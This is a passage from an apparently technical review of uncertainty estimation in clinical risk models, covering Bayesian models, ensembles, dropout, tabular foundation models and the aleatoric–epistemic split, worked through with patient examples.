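The distributions for individual patients differed even more. Fanconi and colleagues plotted them for three patients whom the lasso put at low, medium and high risk. The variational model placed most of its probability near 0 or near 1. The two sampled models' distributions stayed within a limited range around their averages, and the Laplace version was wider than the horseshoe version for all three patients. The three models used the same patients and the same 760 variables, so the differences came from the prior and the approximation.

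A very wide spread in the log-odds could explain the unusual shape of the variational distributions. If a patient's log-odds is exactly −2, the risk is 0.12. If it instead varies around −2 with a standard deviation of 5, most draws give a risk close to 0 or 1, and the average risk rises to about 0.35. This could also explain why the variational model often overestimated risk. Fanconi and colleagues suggest that bell curves may have been the wrong shape for the posterior.

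The Laplace prior had a scale of 0.71, whereas the penalty in the ordinary lasso corresponds to a scale of 0.02, assuming the predictors were scaled the same way in both models. The Bayesian version therefore allowed much larger coefficients, which may be why it discriminated worse.

The comparison cannot establish that the horseshoe intervals were correct, because calibration and discrimination test the average of each patient's distribution and provide little information about its width. Fanconi and colleagues note that there is no true uncertainty to compare the estimates with. They also tried bootstrapping the lasso, which gave results comparable to those of the horseshoe model and may be a viable alternative to the Bayesian approach.

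### Wider uncertainty for Black patients

Under the horseshoe model, the median standard deviation of the predicted risk was 6.5 percentage points for Black patients, 4.6 for Asian patients and 3.9 for White patients. Fanconi and colleagues suggest that the small number of Black patients may explain their result. Only 233 of the 8,439 patients were Black, while 4,630 were White. If the random split kept the proportions, the training data included about 186 Black patients and the test data about 47, so the median of 6.5 is imprecise.

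All of the Bayesian models were most uncertain near a predicted risk of 0.5, and small numbers are probably not the whole explanation. A given error in the log-odds changes the predicted risk p in proportion to p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.5. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Radiation Pneumonitis Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that a Bayesian classifier for lung inflammation after radiotherapy was also most uncertain near 0.5.

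In the chemotherapy data, 22% of Black patients had the outcome, compared with 14% of White patients. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that this difference alone would make the standard deviation about 1.4 times as large for Black patients. The observed ratio was about 1.7. Prostate cancer patients had the lowest median uncertainty of any cancer type, 1.1 points, although there were only 569 of them. Only 12 had the outcome, so nearly all their predicted risks were probably close to zero. Stage IV patients were the largest stage group, yet their uncertainty was higher than that of patients at earlier stages.

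### What varies between neural-network samples

A neural network passes the predictor values through layers of units, each of which combines its inputs using adjustable weights. A network may have millions of weights, and Chen and colleagues point out that many parameter settings of the same type of model can fit the data well. Developers can sample from these settings in several ways.

To build a deep ensemble, researchers train several networks with the same data, structure and training settings, but a different random seed for each. The seed determines the starting weights and the order in which patients' records are used in training. Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022), in *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning*, add that results can differ even with the same seed, because parallel calculations on the hardware may finish in a different order.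 The predicted risk is the average of the networks' predictions, and the spread is their standard deviation.

All the networks in a deep ensemble learn from the same patients, so the spread leaves out the uncertainty from having sampled those patients and not others. Logistic regression is the extreme case because it normally has one best-fitting set of coefficients, which every long enough training run reaches. The spread across seeds is then zero whether the data contain 500 or 40,000 patients, yet the bootstrap interval for one patient under the 500-patient heart attack model ran from 0.08 to 0.58.

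Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step to limit overfitting, and developers normally turn it off for prediction. *Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction* (2025) describes the variant that Gal and Ghahramani introduced in 2016, which keeps dropout on during prediction. The network predicts the same patient's risk many times, and the spread of the results estimates the epistemic uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani showed that this approximates a Bayesian model under certain assumptions.

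In Monte Carlo dropout, the weights are the same in every pass and only the active units change, so the spread of predictions doesn't show how they would vary with a different sample of patients or another training run. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) reports that the estimate also depends on where developers place dropout in the network, and that running more than 20 to 30 passes added little. With a fixed dropout rate, each pass switches off about the same share of units regardless of how many patients were in the training data, so the spread won't necessarily shrink when developers add more patients.

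The third option is a Bayesian neural network trained by variational inference. Each weight has a normal distribution instead of a single value, and each model sample is a complete set of weights drawn from these distributions. The distributions usually describe one region of good weights and treat the weights as independent, so the spread across samples leaves out very different solutions.

| Method | What differs between model samples | What the spread leaves out | Main cost |
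|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | Patients in the training data | Populations unlike the data | One full training run per sample |
| Bayesian logistic regression | Coefficients | Effects that the model's form excludes | One long sampling run |
| Variational Bayesian network | Weights around one solution | Very different solutions | One training run, with up to twice as many parameters |
| Deep ensemble | Starting weights and training order | Other samples of patients | One full training run per network |
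| Monte Carlo dropout | Units switched off | Other samples of patients and other training runs | One training run and many predictions |

The methods can disagree about how uncertain a prediction is. *Hesitation is defeat* (2025) compared model uncertainty with human uncertainty and found that deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout had similar predictive entropy, a measure of total uncertainty, but the standard deviation across predictions was about 65% higher for the ensembles. Despite their narrower spread, the dropout estimates agreed better with human uncertainty.

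For a model with a few dozen predictors, Bayesian logistic regression or the bootstrap is usually feasible, and the uncertainty estimates from both depend on how many similar patients the data contain. Developers who choose the Bayesian model should try several defensible priors. A deep ensemble makes sense for a neural network if training it several times is practical. If each network is also trained on its own bootstrap sample, the spread of predictions will include the effect of sampling patients. Ten networks are enough to improve the average prediction, but far too few to estimate the ends of a 95% interval.

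Monte Carlo dropout is a fallback for networks that take too much computation to retrain. It can help rank predictions from more to less certain, but there is little reason to read its spread as an interval for a patient's risk. Some other ensembles need less computation than deep ensembles. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) tested one in which the member networks share most of their weights. This ensemble's uncertainty estimates were better than those of Monte Carlo dropout and about as good as those of deep ensembles, including on tabular data.

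### Hospital networks that differed only by random seed

Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing the Role of Model Uncertainty for Electronic Health Records*, trained 200 networks, differing only in random seed, to predict whether intensive-care patients would die in hospital. The networks performed almost equally well on the test patients, with a mean c-statistic of 0.862 and a standard deviation of 0.003 across networks. But for some patients, the highest and lowest predicted risks were as much as 57.5 percentage points apart. The researchers also set a separate decision threshold for each network so that it would identify 70% of the deaths. Some patients' predicted risks were still above the threshold in some networks and below it in others.

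The choice of seed could also favour one group of patients over another. Networks that performed better for men tended to perform worse for women, with a correlation of −0.44.

Dusenberry and colleagues then looked for a way to get the same information with fewer computing resources. They built a Bayesian network in which only the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word or medical code, were uncertain. This network had 7.22 million parameters, while each of the ensemble's 200 members had 6.16 million. Its c-statistic was 0.861, against 0.864 for the ensemble's average, and the distributions looked similar for the four patients they plotted.

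This model was less certain about rare words. The ten words with the most certain embeddings were nearly all common ones such as "the" and "and", which appeared more than 40,000 times. The ten least certain words appeared between 112 and 515 times. Their uncertainty values were almost identical, probably because the data had barely moved them from the prior. If a patient's prediction depends on such words, the width of the interval would mostly reflect the prior the developers chose.

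Lopez-Martinez and colleagues studied how this kind of instability affects the ranking of patients by risk. They used the records of about 1.6 million people to predict four kinds of unplanned hospital admission within 30 days, so that a care manager could contact those at highest risk. They trained each model ten times on identical data and compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. Ignoring ties, two runs put a fraction (1 − τ)/2 of patient pairs in opposite order.

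For emergency admissions, τ was 0.965 for logistic regression and 0.931 for the neural network, so the networks reversed the order of about 3% of pairs. For diabetes admissions, τ was 0.906 and 0.588, and the networks reversed about 21%. There were only 701 diabetes admissions among five million predictions, so the models had very few positive cases to learn from. The network was less stable than logistic regression for three of the four outcomes, all but chronic lung disease admissions. Logistic regression's weights always started at zero, but its results still varied somewhat because it, too, was trained on patients in random order.

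Averaging ten networks raised τ for emergency admissions to 0.980, higher than for logistic regression. It also reduced the variation in gender composition among the 30 patients at highest risk, from 10 percentage points between single networks to 5 between averaged ones. The c-statistic did not change.

### Choosing where a network should be uncertain

The priors in Bayesian neural networks rarely express medical knowledge. Developers usually give every weight the same bell curve centred on zero, because nobody knows in advance what value a particular weight should have. *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout, 2026) notes that mean-field networks with such priors have performed worse than ordinary neural networks, and presents a more informative prior for a network that predicts death in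 hospital from health records and chest X-rays.

The researchers first collected inputs on which they thought the network should be uncertain. They made some by corrupting data, for instance by adding noise to a record, reversing its time order or blurring an X-ray. Others came from real patients whose record and X-ray seemed to match poorly. During training, they penalised weights that gave confident predictions on these inputs. The resulting model predicted about as well as the alternatives and was substantially better at identifying which predictions to set aside.

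The network is uncertain about blurred X-rays because its developers designed it to be. This can be a sensible use of a prior, but it means that part of the spread reflects the developers' expectations about difficult cases, and those expectations may not hold for the difficult cases at a particular hospital.

### Tabular foundation models

A tabular foundation model is a large neural network that has already been trained on millions of simulated tables. It takes the table of development patients as input and predicts a new patient's risk in a single pass. The developers of a risk classifier do not train anything or choose a prior. In effect, the process that generated the simulated tables serves as the prior.

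The output approximates the average risk over the posterior, so the spread around that average is lost. A risk of 0.30 could come from plausible models that all give about 0.30, or from a mixture in which half give 0.05 and half give 0.55. Nagler and Rügamer (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Prior-Data Fitted Networks using Martingale Posteriors*, explain that nobody can separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty using this output alone. They propose a way to recover the spread:

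1. Start with the model's prediction for the patient.
2. Simulate the outcome of an imaginary further patient with the same predictor values.
3. Shift the prediction slightly towards that outcome.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and record the distribution of simulated outcomes as one draw from the posterior.
5. Return to step 1 for the next draw.

Nagler and Rügamer report that their method produces well-calibrated credible intervals in seconds. However, the size of each shift depends on the number of patients and predictors in the whole table, not on how many patients resemble a given patient. If developers used the same scheme for a yes/no outcome, two patients with a predicted risk of 0.30 would get the same interval, even if one was typical and the other was one of the few in shock. The intervals may be about the right width on average but still miss the differences between patients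 that make an interval useful. Resampling the table and rerunning the model on each version would be a more direct check and requires no training.

*Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (Ebrahim, 2026) compared the predicted risks from three tabular foundation models with those from a penalised logistic regression, using simulated patients whose true risks were known. One of the models, TabPFN-3.5, was about as well calibrated as logistic regression in 44 of 48 main scenarios and better in the other four, which all had 200 patients and an outcome rate of 3%, or about six events. In a further 1,000 randomly drawn designs, each foundation model was clearly better than logistic regression in at least a quarter, mostly small studies with many predictors, and clearly worse in none.

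Even with 3,000 patients and an outcome rate of 3%, TabPFN-3.5, another foundation model called Mitra-v2 and the logistic regression each met Ebrahim's basic calibration criteria in only 35 to 50% of samples. The third foundation model, TabICLv2, did much worse, largely because one default setting makes its predictions more extreme. At an outcome rate of 10%, changing that setting increased the share of samples in which it met the criteria from 8–13% to 62–71%.

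A pretrained model can help when data are scarce because it brings in information from outside the study, but how much it helps depends on how closely the simulated tables it was trained on resemble the problem. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues, 2026) compared an earlier version of TabPFN with Gaussian processes, an older Bayesian method, on engineering problems with continuous outcomes. The Gaussian processes often gave better intervals when data were scarce, while TabPFN did well on complex problems with more data. A hospital can't use these results to predict how well a pretrained prior will suit its own patients.

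### Reducing the spread without adding patients

In *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Matijevic and Yau first train 200 networks on bootstrap samples. They then train one final network on the original data, with a penalty for disagreeing with the other 200:

loss = misfit to the data + λ × average of |log p_b − log p|

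Here p is the risk the final network predicts for a patient, p_b is the risk predicted by one of the bootstrap networks, and the average is over patients and bootstrap networks. A larger λ makes the final network's predictions closer to those of the bootstrap networks.

Matijevic and Yau tested the method on GUSTO-I, on 4,434 people from the Framingham heart study and on 9,103 seriously ill hospital patients from the SUPPORT study. They measured the average distance between a network's predictions and the median of the bootstrap predictions. They also counted how many predictions deviated significantly, meaning they were further from the median than about 95% of the bootstrap predictions.

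| Dataset | Average distance, standard network | Average distance, penalised network | Significant deviations, standard network | Significant deviations, penalised network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUSTO-I | 0.059 | 0.019 | 87% | 14% |
| Framingham | 0.088 | 0.057 | 55% | 21% |
| SUPPORT | 0.092 | 0.071 | 58% | 40% |

Discrimination was about the same with and without the penalty. Averaging the 200 bootstrap networks brought predictions even closer to the median, but Matijevic and Yau prefer a single network because it is easier to interpret.

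These results are weaker evidence of stability than they look. The penalty pulls the final network towards the bootstrap networks, and the test then measures how close it is to them, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. The 87% for the standard network is also puzzling. A network trained on the original data should behave much like a typical bootstrap network, so only about 5% of its predictions should deviate significantly, and in Matijevic and Yau's simulated data 6% did. The 87% suggests that the standard network differed systematically from the bootstrap networks, and the penalty may have corrected that difference more than it reduced ordinary sampling variation.

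Even a real reduction in spread would not necessarily mean that anyone knew more about a patient's risk. The average squared error of a prediction has two parts:

average squared error = spread² + (average prediction − true risk)²

Suppose individual networks' predictions for a patient average 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If the predictions vary independently, averages of ten networks have a standard deviation of about 0.03. If the patient's true risk is 0.30, averaging reduces the typical error from 0.10 to 0.03. But if the true risk is 0.60, and the networks miss this because the training data contain almost nobody like the patient, the typical error only falls from 0.32 to 0.30. The spread shrinks by the same amount in both cases, so a doctor cannot use it to tell which case applies.

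Averaging and penalties can therefore improve predictions and still leave more uncertainty than the new spread suggests. So can a narrower prior, but it improves predictions only if the assumption behind it is roughly right. The horseshoe prior is a good choice if most of the 760 variables in the chemotherapy data have almost no effect, and its better performance on those data somewhat supports that assumption. Lowering the dropout rate usually narrows the spread too, but adds no information about patients.

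A bootstrap of an averaged or penalised model has to redo the averaging or penalty in each repetition. For Matijevic and Yau's method, 200 repetitions with 200 networks each would require training more than 40,000 networks. Using fewer networks is probably a reasonable compromise, since they found that even 20 bootstrap networks were enough for the penalty to have an effect.

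## Splitting one patient's uncertainty into its two parts

The bootstrap, a posterior and an ensemble each give developers a list of risks for each patient, one from every model sample. The average of the list is the predicted risk. Developers can also use the list to split the patient's total uncertainty into an aleatoric part and an epistemic part.

For a hypothetical patient A, every model sample gives a risk of 0.30. For patient B, half of the samples give 0.05 and half give 0.55. The average is 0.30 for both.

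### The variance split

Each model sample gives the patient a risk p, and p̄ is the average of p over all samples. If we pick a model sample at random and simulate the patient's outcome from it, the patient dies with probability p̄, so the total variance of the outcome is p̄(1 − p̄).

If we knew which sample was right, the variance would be p(1 − p) for that sample. The average of this quantity over the samples is:

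average of p(1 − p) = p̄ − average of p²

The variance of the risks themselves is:

variance of p = average of p² − p̄²

When we add the two equations, the average of p² cancels:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The average of p(1 − p) over the samples is the aleatoric part, and the variance of p is the epistemic part. For patient A, p(1 − p) is 0.21 in every sample and the risks do not vary, so all 0.21 is aleatoric. For patient B, p(1 − p) is 0.0475 in half of the samples and 0.2475 in the other half, so the aleatoric part is their average, 0.1475. Each risk is 0.25 from the mean, so the epistemic part is 0.25², or 0.0625. The two parts again add up to 0.21.

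### The entropy split

Machine-learning researchers more often use entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable an outcome is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 1 bit when p is one half and zero when the outcome is certain. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, set out the usual split:

H(p̄) = average of H(p) + mutual information

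The average entropy is the aleatoric part and the mutual information is the epistemic part. Mutual information is how much we expect to learn about which model sample is right from seeing the patient's outcome. For patient B, we start with even odds that the risk is 0.05 or 0.55, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If B dies, the probability that 0.55 was right rises to 0.55/(0.05 + 0.55), or 92%. If B survives, it falls to 0.45/(0.95 + 0.45), or 32%. The remaining uncertainty averages 0.758 bits, so we expect to learn 0.242 bits. For patient A, all the samples agree, so we would learn nothing about which one is right from the outcome.

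| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Aleatoric part | 0.21 | 0.1475 |
| Epistemic part | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Total entropy (bits) | 0.8813 | 0.8813 |
| Aleatoric part | 0.8813 | 0.6396 |
| Epistemic part | 0 | 0.2417 |

Both totals depend only on the average risk, so they are the same for A and B, and only the list of risks shows how the two differ.

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues show that the choice between variance and entropy can follow from how predictions are scored. Developers should measure uncertainty with variance if they score a model by squared error, as the Brier score does, and with entropy if they use the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

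### Why the epistemic part usually looks small

Patient B is an extreme case. The patient whose five bootstrap predictions were 0.22, 0.35, 0.27, 0.41 and 0.30 has a total variance of 0.214, of which only 0.004, or 2%, is epistemic. For the heart attack patient with a risk of 0.24 and an interval from about 0.08 to 0.58, the epistemic share is about 9%, the inverse of the effective sample size of about 11.

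Small epistemic shares also occur in practice. *Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (2026) forecasts two clinical scores and the size of the hippocampus, a brain region that shrinks in the disease. It uses five networks trained on bootstrap samples. The outcomes are continuous, but the variance splits the same way. The epistemic share of the variance was between 7.9% and 10.3%. For the dementia severity score, it was 3.3% in patients who declined slowly and 10.7% in those who declined rapidly.

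This patient's interval is 50 percentage points wide, even though the epistemic share of the variance is only 9%. The share is small because a single yes/no outcome varies so much and because variance squares the spread. Developers who report the split should therefore also give the standard deviation of the risks or an interval.

### A missing biomarker counts as aleatoric

Suppose patient A's hospital does not measure a certain biomarker. Half of the people who otherwise resemble A have a normal level and a risk of 0.05, and the other half have a high level and a risk of 0.55. If the model is trained on unlimited data without the biomarker, every model sample predicts a risk of 0.30 for all of them, and the split assigns the whole variance of 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 to the aleatoric part.

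Measuring the biomarker, like the blood test in the earlier example, removes some of this aleatoric uncertainty. If the developers estimate both risks well, the average variance falls by 0.0625, which equals patient B's epistemic part. The arithmetic is the same, but patient B's two risks are competing estimates for one person, while the biomarker separates two kinds of people who had received the same estimate.

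Data from more patients with the same predictors would help reduce the uncertainty about patient B's risk, but not patient A's uncertainty. Measuring the biomarker would reduce A's uncertainty on average, but if A's level turns out to be high, the risk becomes 0.55 and the variance rises to 0.2475.

Calling aleatoric uncertainty "irreducible" is therefore misleading without adding "given these predictors". Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that neither kind of uncertainty is absolute, since a change in the setting can turn one into the other.

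A new predictor adds more epistemic uncertainty when fewer patients have it on record. If the developers have the biomarker for only 40 people like A, 20 at each level, the variance of the estimated risk is about 0.0475/20 = 0.002 at the normal level and 0.2475/20 = 0.012 at the high level. Both are far less than the 0.0625 of aleatoric variance that the biomarker removes. With so little data, a predictor that separated people's risks by only a few percentage points might not be worth adding.

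### Wrongly recorded outcomes

A model learns the probability that an outcome is recorded, which may differ from the probability that it happens. Chen and colleagues class noise in recorded outcomes as aleatoric, and give the example of clinicians who assign different diagnoses to the same sample. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) also classes this noise as aleatoric, and adds that aleatoric uncertainty is never exactly zero because every dataset contains some wrongly recorded outcomes.

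If a share e of outcomes is recorded the wrong way round, in both directions equally, a true risk p turns into:

recorded risk = p + e(1 − 2p)

Random recording errors raise the variance most for low-risk patients. With e at 10%, a risk of 0.05 becomes 0.14, and its variance rises from 0.0475 to 0.120. A risk of 0.30 becomes 0.34, and its variance rises only from 0.21 to 0.224.

One-sided errors can have the opposite effect, making the outcome look more predictable than it is. If a hospital misses a fifth of the events and never records a false one, a true risk of 0.30 is recorded as 0.24 and the variance falls to 0.182. With enough data, every model sample will predict a risk near 0.24, so the epistemic part will be close to zero even though that estimate is wrong.

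Developers cannot detect this from the model samples, so they need a second source of information about the outcomes, such as a review of some records or a second clinician's reading. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Radiation Pneumonitis Risk Prediction* adds a third part for ambiguous labels, because clinicians can grade the same lung inflammation differently. This seems sensible for outcomes that depend on judgement, and less necessary for death.

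### The aleatoric part is an average of guesses

The splits are correct as mathematics. The dispute is about whether the two parts deserve their names.

For patient B, the aleatoric part is 0.1475, but if one of the two risks is right, the true outcome variance is either 0.0475 or 0.2475. Wimmer and colleagues stress that the aleatoric part is only a best guess that depends on what the model has learned so far, and is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value.

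Wimmer and colleagues give the example of a model with no information about a patient, for which every risk from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The entropy split makes 0.72 bits of the uncertainty aleatoric and only 0.28 bits epistemic, although one would expect nearly all of it to be epistemic. The epistemic part reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half of the samples give a risk of 0 and half give 1, even though these samples exclude every risk in between. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between models more than it measures ignorance. The variance split has the same weakness, since it makes two thirds of the uncertainty aleatoric when every risk is equally plausible.

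They also object that mutual information depends on the average risk, even when the spread is the same. If half of the samples give a risk of 0.45 and half give 0.55, mutual information is 0.007 bits. With 0.05 and 0.15, the variance is still 0.0025, but mutual information is 0.021 bits. This is less of a problem in medicine, because going from 0.05 to 0.15 triples a patient's risk, while going from 0.45 to 0.55 raises it by about a fifth. When the spread is small, mutual information is roughly 0.72 divided by the effective sample size, which is useful to know.

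The deeper objection is to treating total uncertainty as the sum of the two parts. Before any training, good measures of total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If they share the same scale, subtracting one from the other gives zero aleatoric uncertainty, even when outcomes really are random. Wimmer and colleagues suggest that with limited data, total minus epistemic uncertainty could at best be a lower bound on the true aleatoric uncertainty.

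In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that two categories are too few. Researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" to describe the spread of real outcomes, a model's uncertainty, its accuracy, and the amount of uncertainty that more data would resolve. The paper defines the last as the expected reduction in uncertainty after training on new data of a stated kind. The epistemic part of the split, the mutual information, only estimates this reduction. Bickford Smith and colleagues trained very simple models on 1 to 1,000 data points and compared the estimate with the actual reduction. The estimate could be far off when there were few data points.

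For Patient B, the split implies that more data would reduce the variance by 0.0625 on average. If the true risk is 0.55, more data will raise the variance from 0.21 to 0.2475. If it is 0.30, both halves of the samples were wrong, and the variance will end up back at 0.21. The 0.0625 average holds only if the model samples describe our ignorance correctly.

The distinction is still useful despite these objections. Hüllermeier and Waegeman acknowledge the argument that the source of uncertainty may not matter to someone who has to decide at once, but point out that people can often postpone a decision or look for more information. It then matters whether a risk of 0.30 comes from models that agree or models that disagree. The epistemic part is a reasonable measure of disagreement among the models on the list, but not of everything that might be wrong with the risk.

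### Errors that all the model samples share

The epistemic part leaves out any error shared by every model sample. Suppose the model now includes the biomarker, and the risk is 0.05 for the half of people with normal levels but 0.55 for the quarter with very low levels and the quarter with very high levels. A logistic regression that can only fit a steady rise or fall in the log-odds will find no trend and give everybody a risk of about 0.30. The list of risks will look just like patient A's. Here the predictors identify who is at 0.55, so the uncertainty about which risk a patient has is epistemic, but the split puts all of it in the aleatoric part.

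In *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) show the same effect with simulated data on a continuous outcome. In one region, the true curve was hard to learn and the data had almost no noise. A deep ensemble fitted the curve badly there, yet its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty was substantial and its estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low.

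They then generated 20 datasets and trained ten networks on each to measure how much of the ordinary variation between models the ensemble captured. Predictions varied with both the data and the random seed, but the ten-network ensemble captured only the variation from the seed. The other methods they tested, including bootstrap ensembles, also failed to capture all of the variation. Jiménez and colleagues recommend treating any epistemic estimate as a lower bound and checking for shared errors separately on held-out data. In the biomarker example, a calibration check within each biomarker group would reveal the error, because the observed rates would be 5% and 55%.

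Barreñada and colleagues show how much the epistemic part of a patient's uncertainty can depend on which models are included. They estimated the risk that an ovarian tumour was malignant for 100 real patients, using models trained on 400 to 10,000 patients from a synthetic dataset that imitated hospital records. When they redrew only the training sample, the middle 95% of a patient's risk estimates spanned 0.22 on average with 400 training patients and 0.04 with 10,000. They then also varied the type of model, the definitions of some measurements, the handling of missing values and the hospital that supplied the data. This gave 594 versions of the modelling process, each repeated on 100 training samples. With 10,000 training patients, the average span was then 0.39, and for one patient it was 0.99.

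Variance grows with the square of the spread, so a spread of 0.39 instead of 0.04 implies an epistemic part roughly 100 times as large for the same patients. Some of the 594 versions were less defensible than others, which probably widened the range. But all of them used the same six predictors, so the study left out the choice of predictors, one of the most important choices developers make.

### Whether the estimates separate in tests

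Researchers can't observe either part directly, so they test the split indirectly. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 19 methods on two collections of labelled photographs, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. For the 12 methods that produce a distribution of predictions, it applied the entropy split to each image, ranked the images by each part, and checked whether images with a large aleatoric part also had a large epistemic part. The correlation between the two rankings was at least 0.78 for all 12 methods on ImageNet, and at least 0.93 for 11 of them on CIFAR-10.

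Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in the ImageNet training data. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45. They got a correlation of only 0.15 when they paired an ordinary network's uncertainty with an unrelated measure, the distance between a new image and the training images. This suggests that developers who want to flag unfamiliar patients might do better with a separate measure of unfamiliarity than with the epistemic part of a split.

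de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reply that correlation is the wrong test. If the two real uncertainties occur together, good estimates of them must correlate. They propose changing one kind of uncertainty at a time and seeing which estimate moves. They trained models on between 1% and 100% of the data, which should change only the epistemic part, and shuffled between 0% and 100% of the labels, which should change mainly the aleatoric part.

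Their error score is 0 for perfect separation. By the same formula, a method that reported total uncertainty as both the epistemic and the aleatoric part would score 0.5, a useful benchmark. The table shows the entropy split's scores on two of their datasets, one of wines with 13 features and three classes and one of brain activity recordings (EEG). Flipout and DropConnect are two other ways of randomly varying a network's weights.

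| Method | Wine table | EEG recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.645 | 0.608 |
| DropConnect | 0.373 | 0.811 |
| Flipout | 0.337 | 0.448 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.454 | 0.531 |

On the EEG data, three of the four methods did worse than not separating the two uncertainties. de Jong and colleagues conclude that split uncertainties "are not ready to be trusted out-of-the-box".

Their results were better in one important case, an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet. The epistemic part followed the amount of data closely (a correlation of 0.97 with the loss of accuracy) and hardly responded to label noise (0.015). The aleatoric part followed label noise, as it should, but it also followed the amount of data (0.95). The test used only four data sizes and four noise levels in a single run, so these correlations are imprecise. They also ignore the size of a change, so an aleatoric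 part that drifted steadily by a negligible amount would score as badly as one that doubled.

Both groups found that the aleatoric part changes with the amount of training data, but not in the same direction. Wimmer and colleagues saw it fall in three of four comparisons as they added training images, while de Jong and colleagues saw it rise on CIFAR-10. The results may differ because de Jong and colleagues trained for more rounds when data were scarce, which can make networks overconfident and the aleatoric part too small. If so, developers can't assume they know whether their estimate of the aleatoric part is too large or too small.

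Later evidence is also mixed. *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers swapped up to half of the "cat" and "dog" labels in CIFAR-10. The aleatoric part rose and accuracy fell, but images with a large aleatoric part still tended to have a large epistemic part at every noise level. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) combines several programs that outline the hippocampus on brain scans, and does not assign their disagreement to either kind of uncertainty. A poor scan contains less information, which is aleatoric, but the programs may also disagree because the scan is unlike those used in training, which is epistemic.

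*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports separating the two parts more successfully, on text. The aleatoric part had a correlation of 0.78 with disagreement between human annotators, while the epistemic part was associated with the model's errors. But the aleatoric part followed human disagreement only where the data included labels from several annotators. A hospital could collect several labels for an X-ray by having it read more than once, but not for a patient's 30-day survival, which can be observed only once.

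Most of these tests used image networks with many classes, and few used medical risk classifiers. A logistic regression with a dozen predictors and thousands of patients should separate the two parts much better, because its estimation uncertainty is easier to measure. Shared errors can still affect it, so developers should test the split on their own model and data.

### Checks a developer can run

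Developers can adapt the tests of de Jong and colleagues by changing one thing at a time, refitting all the model samples, and comparing the epistemic and aleatoric parts for the same test patients. They should repeat any tuning after each change, and look at rare patients separately as well as at averages.

A developer can check the split by training the model on a quarter of the patients and then on all of them. The epistemic part should fall to about a quarter of its earlier value, because this variance is inversely proportional to the number of patients. If it does not fall, it probably reflects the method's settings, such as a fixed dropout rate, more than the data. The average aleatoric part should hardly change. If it falls considerably, part of what looked aleatoric came from a poor fit.

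To **add label noise**, the developer flips a known share of the training outcomes at random, then uses the formula for the recorded risk to calculate how much the aleatoric part should change. For a patient whose risk is 0.05, flipping 10% of the outcomes should raise the aleatoric part from 0.0475 to about 0.120.

How the epistemic part should change as the aleatoric part rises depends on whether the split uses variance or entropy. Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk as the death rate among n similar patients. The variance of that rate is p(1 − p)/n, so for a fixed n it rises in proportion to the aleatoric variance, p(1 − p), even when the method works perfectly. Mutual information stays at roughly 0.72/n bits. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) measures the percentage rise in the epistemic part for each percentage rise in the aleatoric part. In this simple model, that measure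 should be about 0 for the entropy split and about 1 for the variance split, so a developer who expected the epistemic variance to stay constant would reject a sound method.

When the developer removes an important predictor, the average aleatoric part should rise, because the model can no longer separate patients with different risks. The epistemic part should usually stay the same or fall, with the largest drops in patients who have a rare value of that predictor, such as shock in the heart attack data.

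| Change | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four times as many patients | About the same | About a quarter | About a quarter |
| 10% of outcomes flipped | Changes by a calculable amount | Changes roughly in proportion | About the same |
| Important predictor removed | Rises on average | Usually the same or lower | Usually the same or lower |

Comparing the total with real outcomes can show whether it leaves out some uncertainty. If a model is well calibrated, the average of p̄(1 − p̄) over new patients should be close to its Brier score. If the average is 0.15 and the Brier score is 0.18, the total leaves out some uncertainty, and so do both parts of the split. A match is only weak reassurance, because the model that gave everyone 0.30 in the biomarker example would also produce a match.

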